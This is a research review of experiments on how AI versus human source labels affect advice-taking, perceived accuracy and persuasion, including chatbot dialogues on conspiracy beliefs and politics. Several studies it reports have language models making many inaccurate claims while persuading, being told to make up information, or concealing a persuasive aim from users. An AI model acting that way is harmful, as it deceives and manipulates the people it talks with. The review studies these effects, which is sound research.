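Most of these experiments used the word "algorithm" or described a statistical model. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) used labels closer to the AI that people now meet at work and at home. As part of a university course, 69 people played city managers in an online game. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications a grant programme would receive, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. The advice supposedly came from "enterprise AI" (a system used by the city), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human professional. The researchers had written all the numerical advice in advance.

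Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.38 when it came from the enterprise AI, 0.41 when it came from the personal AI and 0.44 when it came from the human expert. None of the differences was statistically significant. For the personal AI and the human expert, the reported difference and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 in the human's favour to 0.05 in the AI's. That interval is too wide to treat the two as equal, and Liu and Sinchaisri say they have not shown equivalence.

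Liu and Sinchaisri also summarised the same rounds by fitting a single weight to all the revisions for each source. The fitted weight was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert, which moved the enterprise AI from last place to first. This weight depends much more on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 units away, and 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away. The weights for the two rounds are 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5, but the fitted weight is 0.79 because the round with the larger gap counts a hundred times as much.

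The larger problem is that each source came with different forecasting tasks, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. If people gave the human expert's advice more weight, the reason could be the label, the task or earlier practice. The experiment shows that people use advice under all three labels, but not whether the label changed how much they used it.

In two rounds, participants saw advice from both AIs. The fitted weights in their final forecasts were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast. Participants still relied partly on their own judgement when they had a second AI opinion, although the two AIs together accounted for nearly two-thirds of the weight.

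### What an average weight can hide

An average weight of about 0.4, like those in Liu and Sinchaisri's game, may describe few of the participants. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) reanalysed three data sets, including data from Logg and colleagues, and found three peaks in each. Many answers had a weight of exactly 0, many had a weight of exactly 1, and the rest fell in between.

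Their "dual-hurdle" model treats this as two steps. A judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it completely or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then has to decide how far to move. The average weight is therefore:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

Here are four invented groups with the same average:

| Group | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Weight among those who compromise | Average weight |
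|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose an AI label produced group C and a human label produced group D. The AI label would have led an extra 10% of people to reject the advice and another 10% to accept it completely, but comparing averages would show no source effect.

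The difference between the groups matters most when the advice is wrong. Suppose each group has 100 people who correctly estimate a quantity at 100, and an AI then tells them it is 200. In group A, everyone changes their estimate to 140. In group B, 60 people keep the right answer and 40 switch to 200. The average error is 40 in both groups, but a warning or a second opinion would need to reach everyone in group A and only 40 people in group B.

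In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised most often and relatively rarely adopted advice completely, so real data usually look more like group C or D than group B. But the mix of responses varied greatly between studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

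Himmelstein and Budescu also used the model to describe algorithm appreciation more precisely. In data from Logg and colleagues, they found that labelling advice as an algorithm's affected whether people initially chose to decline it, adopt it or compromise, but not how far they moved when they compromised. Both the public and the national security professionals were more likely to adopt advice completely when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals had looked almost indifferent to the source because the average weight they gave advice was low.

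Himmelstein and Budescu describe the initial decision as low-effort and the averaging as high-effort. If they are right, people use the label as a cue before they have thought much about the advice, much as the elaboration likelihood model would predict. But they assume this difference in effort. They infer the steps from people's final answers and do not measure how hard anyone thought.

A null result can also change under this analysis. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed their own forecasting data and found algorithm appreciation that the earlier analysis had missed. It appeared in the initial decision, for forecasts with a long time horizon.

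Averages can be just as misleading about whether people obtain advice. In a later part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within a time limit. With four-character codes, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. Of the 69 participants, 29 obtained it in both rounds, 28 in neither, and 12 in exactly one. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, about 34 would have done so exactly once. The rate was 43% with six-character codes and 40% with eight. With ten characters it was 30% or 20%, depending on the time limit, partly because more attempts failed.

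Even the full distribution of weights leaves out changes in confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, a paper on overconfidence, points out that advice can change how likely people think each possible answer is, as well as their best guess. In the photograph experiment, the label affected people's confidence as well as their estimates. Participants rated the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth, and after the advice this rose by 8.6 percentage points under the algorithm label and by 4.5 under the human one.

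### From numbers to arguments

Experiments with numerical advice are well suited to measuring what people infer from a quality cue. The word "algorithm" had effects of 0.10 to 0.16 in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, about as large as the unadjusted gap of 0.16 that Bailey and colleagues found between poor and good advisers. This rough comparison across studies suggests that people can take the word as a fairly strong sign of quality when the question is numerical.

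A cue like this helps people only if it is accurate. Bailey and colleagues warn that a misleading description leads people to miss the benefit of good advice or give too much weight to bad advice. Someone who sees only a number has few ways to notice the mistake. They may recognize a wildly implausible number, but they can't tell a moderately wrong one from a correct one.

An argument gives people more to evaluate than a number does, because they can notice a gap in the reasoning, check a fact or think of a counterexample. In the judge-advisor system, the advice usually includes no reasoning for experimenters to vary, so the experiments can't show whether people would weigh an AI's arguments by their strength or accept them because they are labeled as coming from an AI.

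The typical adviser in these experiments also has nothing to gain. Many tasks have a correct answer, the adviser supplies an estimate, and the judge has little reason to suspect a motive. Someone arguing for a policy, by contrast, is trying to change the reader's mind, often on a question that involves values as well as facts. People who trust an algorithm to estimate a weight may therefore respond differently when an AI tells them how to vote.

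## Experiments with labelled written arguments

Researchers have put different author labels on identical arguments to test whether the label changes how people rate an argument and how much it persuades them. An AI label often lowers the ratings but has had much less effect on what people believe afterward.

### Four policy messages under three labels

The policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is the fullest test of whether people changed their minds. Participants, recruited in July 2024 through the paid-survey website Prolific, each read one of four messages of about 100 words. The messages argued for paying college athletes salaries, for making social media platforms legally liable for harmful posts, against geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), and against drug imports. The researchers chose little-debated topics because people with weak opinions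 are easier to persuade, which leaves more room for a label to make a difference.

The label was hard to miss. People in the AI group read that the researchers had collected opinions from several expert AI models, then picked a number from 1 to 10 to choose which model's text they would read. People in the human group chose a policy expert in the same way. Of those who saw either label, 92.0% believed it. This figure is generous because Gallegos and colleagues also counted people who had not wondered about the author before they were asked in the survey.

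These are the average results, all on scales from 0 to 100:

| Label | Rise in support | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but based on the confidence intervals, the AI label could have reduced the message's effect by as much as a little under a fifth compared with no label, and about 27% compared with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to labelling laws, since human-written text would usually have no label.

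Older people may be an exception. Among them, the AI-labelled message was 3.13 points less persuasive than the human-labelled one, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 5.80. The label would hardly matter at the low end of that range, but would cancel more than half of the average shift at the high end. The result remained barely significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.044), and no other subgroup showed anything similar. I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

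Both labels described credible sources, so the similar results do not show that people ignored the source. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that the word "expert" may help a human author more than an AI.

The researchers had also instructed GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation in each message. The message about college athletes cited the NCAA, which runs college sports, and a Drexel University study that valued an average college football player at $178,000 a year. It then quoted a former basketball player who had become a television analyst. A reader who distrusted the AI could still have trusted Drexel. Sources may therefore have influenced readers a good deal in this experiment, but through the citations in the text, which were the same for everyone.

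The procedure could also have hidden a small effect. When people rated the policy a second time, the survey showed them their first answer, which may have encouraged them to stay close to it. This would shrink the shifts in all three groups and any gaps between them. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result in live chats, where an equivalence test ruled out label effects larger than 3.7 points.

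### Persuasion without approval

Aydin and Malle had already found that people could find an AI and a human legal adviser equally persuasive while approving less of the AI. In their first study, however, each person met only one kind of adviser, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI adviser had no human adviser to favor instead.

In the second study, each participant read one legal case and then two opposing arguments, one labelled as coming from a "legal advisor" and the other from an "AI legal advisor". The researchers varied which adviser took which side and which argument came first. This design made it easy for any dislike of AI to affect how participants judged its reasoning, because they could side with the human instead.

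The arguments again worked about equally well under both labels. In the parole case, an argument for parole raised support by 1.83 points and an argument against lowered it by 4.84. In the insanity case, the shifts were 7.29 and 2.52 points. For each case, the data were about six times as likely if the two advisers were equally persuasive as if they differed. Yet people approved of the human adviser more, by 62 to 51 in the parole case and 69 to 45 in the insanity case.

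Aydin and Malle conclude that people process the content of advice and evaluate its source along two separate paths.

### Advice to lie

Changing an opinion in a survey has no financial consequences, but *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did when money was at stake. Its 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Payoffs ranged from £0.50 for reporting a 1 to £3 for reporting a 6, and the researchers paid one participant in ten. Nobody could check an individual report, but lying shows up in the group average, which would be about 3.5 if everyone were honest.

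Before rolling, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other people had written some of the advice, and the rest came from GPT-J, an early open-source language model that the researchers had trained further on the human-written texts. The researchers told half of the readers whether a person or an AI had written their advice. A separate group read no advice.

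Advice to lie made people lie more, whether a person or an AI model had written it, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Telling people who had written the advice did not change its effect. Only this last result bears on the source effect, because the human and AI advice also differed in wording.

Leib and colleagues point out that people who are tempted to break a rule look for a justification, and advice can supply one even if it comes from a machine. Someone who wants permission to claim an extra pound or two has little reason to care how good the argument is or who made it, so these participants' indifference to the source doesn't show that they weighed the advice on its merits. The search for a justification would also explain why advice to be honest had no effect, since that advice didn't supply one.

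### Where labels do change judgements

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, is less reassuring than these three experiments. It reports that people are often more sceptical of AI-labelled content than of the same content under a human name. Much of the evidence comes from people's judgements of the text. Palmer and Spirling, for example, found that readers' preference for political arguments fell slightly when they learned that an AI had written them.

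*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample. It used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from postal addresses, while most of the other experiments used volunteers from online panels, who may be unusually familiar with AI. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

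The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range, and interest in learning more about the policy by about 3% of the range. Support for the policy changed little (−0.022 points). The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.06, so any loss of support was probably smaller than the loss of perceived accuracy.

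This null result for support is weaker evidence than the one from Gallegos and colleagues. Everyone in the British study read an article, and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the design can't show that the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no persuasion to reduce. The label also came at the end, too late to affect how people read the text.

The two experiments have different results for perceived accuracy, and sample size does not seem to be the reason. The standard errors that Gallegos and colleagues report imply that their AI label lowered perceived accuracy by at most about 2.7 points out of 100 compared with no label, so a drop of 4 points should have been detectable. The difference may come from the labels' wording, which was "expert AI model" in one experiment and "ChatGPT" in the other. Familiarity with AI in journalism may matter too. Wang and colleagues first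 showed a random half of their participants a few neutral sentences saying that news organisations had begun to use generative AI. The interaction they report implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points in this half and 0.24 in the other.

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, found much larger effects with 199 people in the UK. They used GPT-4 to write arguments about invented subjects, such as a stomach drug called Celunova, and varied both the kind of author and the author's expertise. The average persuasiveness ratings, from 0 to 100, were:

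| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

Labelling the author an expert made no significant difference, whether the author was human or AI. The human expert scored significantly higher than the expert AI in all three subjects, by 11 to 20 points. Gallegos and colleagues found a gap of one point between almost the same two labels, so the word "expert" can't fully explain their null result.

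A more likely explanation is the question that participants answered. In the UK study, they read a dialogue in which a character called Robert wonders whether to take Celunova and a friend shows him the argument. They then rated how likely Robert was to take the drug, so they were predicting how someone else would react to an AI's advice. People are not necessarily good at such predictions. The researchers who predicted the results of the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues expected algorithm aversion, but the effect went in the opposite direction.

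A label can also affect how much people remember. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found that disclosing at the start that AI had created a public health message made the message less credible. People also retained 17% less of the information, perhaps because they read it less carefully. The institution kept its credibility when it disclosed the use of AI at the start, but people found it considerably less trustworthy if they discovered this afterwards.

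Labels seem to work more directly on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades largely because it appears to record a real event, and an AI label takes that evidence away. Labelling a written argument leaves its reasoning intact, although readers may become less sure of its facts.

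### Why ratings can fall while persuasion does not

Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably match how much the messages persuaded them. One reason may be that questions about accuracy or integrity prompt people to think about the author, while a question about whether colleges should pay athletes does not.

In the legal cases, moral distrust may also have been irrelevant. The participants had read the facts themselves, so they could follow an argument for parole without believing that the adviser had integrity. The adviser's integrity would matter if it were their only source for the facts.

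But the label may also have reduced persuasion by too little for the experiment to detect. Suppose an article would raise support for a policy by 10 points if readers believed all of it, and that readers discount it in proportion to their doubts. A label that makes the article seem 4% less accurate would then reduce the shift by 0.4 points. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues was designed to detect a gap of 3 points, so it would show no visible change in persuasion even if people applied their doubts consistently.

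The same problem affects the second study by Aydin and Malle, despite its much larger gap in approval. In the insanity case, people approved of the AI about a third less than of the human. The average shift in opinion was about 5 points, so if the AI had also been a third less persuasive, the two advisers would have differed by about 2 points. Roughly 100 people read this case, which is too few to detect such a gap reliably. The Bayes factors favour equal persuasion when compared with the range of differences that the analysis treated as plausible, but that does not rule out a gap of 2 points. The first study gives better evidence for two separate paths, because people who approved more of an adviser did not shift further towards the advice. Proportional discounting predicts that they would.

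Pooled evidence is also consistent with a gap between what people say and what they do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, and AI was less effective only at changing what people said they intended to do. The similar effects on perceptions are less consistent with the studies of labelled text, many of which found lower ratings for text labelled as AI-written.

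### Style without a label

Readers may react to a text's style before they know who wrote it. To isolate the effect of style, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, rewrote each piece of advice in three styles while keeping its facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning the same. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the expert version was structured around principles, and the online forum version was informal and drew on experience. The 285 American participants saw the advice with a correct source label, a wrong one or none, and rated it on ten questions.

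Without any label, people rated the expert-style advice above the AI-style advice on eight of the ten questions. The largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice suited the person's situation. Correct labels added little to this preference. Researchers who compared real AI advice with real expert advice, each correctly labelled, could easily have mistaken such a difference in style for distrust of AI.

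Wrongly labelling AI-style advice as coming from an expert or a forum raised its ratings for both overall quality and suitability by 0.42 standard deviations. Kapadia and colleagues conclude that inaccurate labels distort people's judgement more than accurate ones improve it. I am less sure about the result for suitability, because correct labels raised that rating too, by 0.40. Simply having a label may have made advice seem more suitable.

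All ten questions asked for ratings or intentions, and nobody in the study invested any money. The researchers also constructed the AI style, so the results don't show that people dislike AI writing in general. By contrast, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice, whichever label it carried. However, 31% of participants failed a recall check, so the label may have been easy to overlook.

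### Crossing labels with the quality of the argument

None of the experiments so far shows whether an AI label makes people better or worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a label matters most when people have little at stake. A direct test would independently vary the label, the strength of the argument and its personal relevance, as the 1981 experiment did with human sources. Few experiments do even part of this.

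Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, come closest to testing when the source of advice stops mattering. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw all of the comments under one label, or under none, and rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5.

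Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84 overall. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, but 3.35 when labelled as written by a human. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.3 points under the AI label and only 0.5 under the human one. A label saying that a human had written the comment with AI assistance had almost the same effect as the plain human label.

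This pattern looks more like a change in how carefully people read than the effect of a simple cue. People who saw the two mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took 28 minutes on average. The human label made people lenient, but the AI label, surprisingly, left them about as critical as they were with no label.

The size of the effect calls for some caution. It is almost a whole point on a five-point scale, several times what Wang and colleagues found for perceived accuracy. Nahar and colleagues also gave everyone a short introduction to logical fallacies and then asked them to judge logic, which few people do when scrolling through comments. They chose fairly neutral topics, did not vary personal relevance, and did not ask whether anyone came to agree with a comment.

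In an experiment in China, 433 people read eight posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half of the posts were accurate and half repeated known rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones, which is the opposite of what a label should do if it is meant to help people spot misinformation.

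One proposed explanation is that people associate machines with objectivity, so the notice made false claims seem more objective, while accurate explanations lost the authority of a human expert. The experiment did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had selected accurate posts that a pilot group found credible and false posts that the group found hard to believe, so less certain readers would rate both closer to the middle of the scale.

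This experiment also measured personal relevance by asking people how much each topic mattered to them. Relevance changed the effect of the notice in only one of four tests. In that test, the notice raised the credibility of false posts more among people who cared about the topic, the opposite of what we would expect from the elaboration likelihood model. But people who care about disease prevention may differ from others in many ways, including what they already know about it. Randomly assigning people to high or low relevance avoids this problem.

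Two other experiments offer partial evidence. Teigen and colleagues compared statistical arguments with weaker ones based on a personal story. The type of argument significantly changed the AI label's effect for politics, but not for health or finance. In *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans?*, Ji and Zhang (2026) found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation seem less persuasive. The label had a smaller effect when the quality of the argument was made prominent. The theory would predict this if people who pay attention to the arguments rely less on the label.

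All four of these experiments used ratings or predictions of persuasion, and none assigned people at random to high or low personal relevance. One reason may be the sample size a full test would need. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 1,000 people to detect a 3-point gap between two labels. Testing whether that gap is 3 points larger among people with nothing at stake would take about 4,000, because researchers would have to estimate the gap in two half-sized groups, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds to the error. Testing whether a difference of that size also depends on the strength of the argument would take about 16,000, compared with the 145 people in the 1981 experiment.

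## Experiments with live AI conversations

Unlike a written argument, a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons and objections. This could make the source matter less, because the content fits the listener better, or more, because people may react socially to whoever they think is talking to them. Researchers can separate these possibilities by describing the same chatbot in different ways.

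### One chatbot, described as an AI or a person

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against it, and rated their confidence again. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone.

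Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of a model that leaves out both features. That model drops six terms at once, including every interaction between the description, the tone and the type of belief, so the Bayes factor works out at roughly nine to one per term. This is good evidence, but not as strong as the overall figure makes it look.

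A modest source effect could still exist. The estimated difference between the two types of belief had a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The comparison between "AI" and "expert" splits the same people into two groups of similar size, so its margin should be similar. Given that margin and the reported p-values, the true gap could be as large as almost 4 points.

The word "expert" also only implied that the adviser was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly wrote as if they had talked to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the conclusion held when the researchers counted every dropout as unpersuaded.

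*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure and did find a source effect. Its 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and most debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. To make the supposed human believable, the researchers presented the chatbot as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, delayed its replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

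Belief fell by about 13 points under the human label and 7 under the AI label. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral and to worry less about losing face in front of it. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and a statistical analysis linked this rating to the smaller change in belief. However, they gave the rating after the conversation, so some may have marked the AI down because they had found its arguments unconvincing.

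The size of the gap depends on whether the analysis includes 87 people whom Ballot and colleagues removed from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human. About 180 remained. People who resist an argument may also be quicker to suspect its author. If so, removing them would have made the human label look more effective. If the 87 had shifted as much as the AI group did, including them would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had not shifted at all, the gap would be under 2 points.

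Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one, but they tested neither. Health matters more to people personally, and public opinion of chatbots may have soured between the two studies. The first reason conflicts with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people rely less on the source as a cue when they care about the topic. Ballot and colleagues instead use a theory in which people who care treat the source as extra information.

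In both experiments, people changed their minds at least as much when they thought they were talking to a human rather than an AI, so the AI label does not explain why these conversations are persuasive. The experiments do not show whether an AI label reduces persuasion on some subjects, such as health.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first study, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory had three rounds of chat with GPT-4. In the baseline version, the AI tried to persuade them with evidence and reasoning that addressed what they had said. The table shows the average fall in belief on a 0–100 scale.

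| Version | Change from the baseline | Fall in belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Just-the-Facts | Instruction to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Concise | Replies about half as long | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Adversarial | Notice that the exchange would be a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Overt | Notice that the AI would try to change the person's mind | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
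| No Facts | Instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the No Facts version differed clearly from the baseline. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Every participant knew they were talking to an AI, so the large difference came from the content. The result doesn't show which part of the content mattered, because the instruction removed facts, cited sources and logical argument together.

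The other versions had similar results, but the study was too small to rule out sizable differences. With about 130 people in most groups, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 to 7 points from the baseline, more than half of the baseline effect. It can show that a feature was not essential, but it could easily have missed one that contributed a quarter of the effect.

A second study, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message that addressed the person's stated reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Compared with the unrelated chat, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (uncertainty range 58% to 101%), so the back-and-forth may have added a good deal or nothing.

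This fits a comparison on political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message had about 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect. Much of the persuasion in a live conversation therefore probably works as it does when people read a good argument, and the experiments with labelled texts remain relevant to chatbots.

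Costello and colleagues also examined whether people need to trust AI to be persuaded by it. They combined data from their second study and two earlier experiments, in which all 2,594 participants had rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 beforehand. Each additional point of trust went with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. But even people one standard deviation below average in trust reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than similar people who had an unrelated chat. The researchers did not assign people to trust AI more or less, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people may explain part of the pattern.

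Participants' own explanations were similar. Most of those who changed their minds mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those who did not change their minds complained of shallow or insufficient evidence, but some also called the AI biased. The source may therefore matter more when people reject an argument than when they accept one, although people often misjudge what influenced them.

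### Persuasive facts need not be true

Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for the idea that people respond to evidence, because the AI was mostly arguing for the truth. The research on political issues shows what can happen when an AI argues for whatever position it is assigned.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model had to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

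The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims the AI made in each conversation, a measure they call information density. This measure explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the facts-and-evidence strategy often made the AI less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under the other strategies to 62%, while the number of claims rose from under 10 per conversation to over 25. That works out to roughly twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones per conversation.

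False claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make up information, and its persuasiveness did not change significantly, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the evidence suggests that false claims were a by-product of trying to supply more information.

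In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found evidence that false claims persuade listeners as well as true ones. They studied 18,978 conversations in which AI systems and humans, including champion debaters, tried to persuade people. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

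These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned true and false claims. One experiment came closer to varying the amount of information directly. The researchers limited an AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, which cut its claims per conversation from 37 to about 12. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had trained against the AI. The shorter, slower messages may also have given people more time to think of objections.

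Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments constant in 1981 to rule out this last explanation. If the last explanation is right, a content effect in an AI conversation may come from a heuristic cue, without people weighing the content at all.

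The theory predicts that attitudes based on such cues fade faster. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the human persuaders' effect had also fallen, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the effect of the AI's faster and denser messages did not fade any more quickly than that of human ones.

More information is not always more persuasive, either. In the conspiracy experiment, the Concise version cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger than the baseline, and the data make a loss of more than 1.5 points unlikely. The two research teams counted claims differently, which limits the comparison. Another possible explanation is that someone who believes a conspiracy theory for one or two specific reasons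 needs an answer to those reasons, and further facts add little.

### Disclosing the AI's identity or its intent

A notice about the source might put listeners on guard even if they are poor at spotting false claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of notice with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot in July 2026. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the facts-and-evidence strategy from the 2025 experiments. Participants read that it represented a campaign promoting the policy.

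The control group saw no notice. The identity-disclosure group saw a card for at least ten seconds stating that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires this kind of information. The intent-disclosure group saw the same card with added text stating that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and had orders to hide its aim. The added text also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions.

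Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with identity disclosure and 6.3 with intent disclosure.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to show that identity disclosure made little difference. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they found a difference of 0.06 points between identity disclosure and no notice. The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, was well within those bounds. The difference would have counted as negligible even with a bound of 2.1 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

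This is much stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone, but it answers a narrow question. When the researchers asked participants who they had been talking to, 98% of the control group and 99% of the others said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. The experiment therefore compared people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who knew it and had also read it on a card. It can't show how people would have responded if they had believed the campaigner was human, which Boissin and Ballot tested.

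Intent disclosure told people something they did not already know. It reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with identity disclosure alone (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people given the intent disclosure did not correctly recall it afterwards. If it affected only those who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

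People who saw the intent notice stayed engaged. They sent slightly more messages, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.5% of the identity-disclosure group. They also reported thinking of more counterarguments and being more aware of an attempt to persuade them, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Their anger did not rise significantly. But participants answered the questions about counterarguments, awareness and anger only after the final attitude rating, so the answers can't establish that counterarguing caused the smaller shift. Some people may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind after reading that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

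The intent notice described the AI's goal, its method and its orders to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Discovering the concealment may have bothered people more than the attempt to persuade them. A notice that stated only the goal might work less well.

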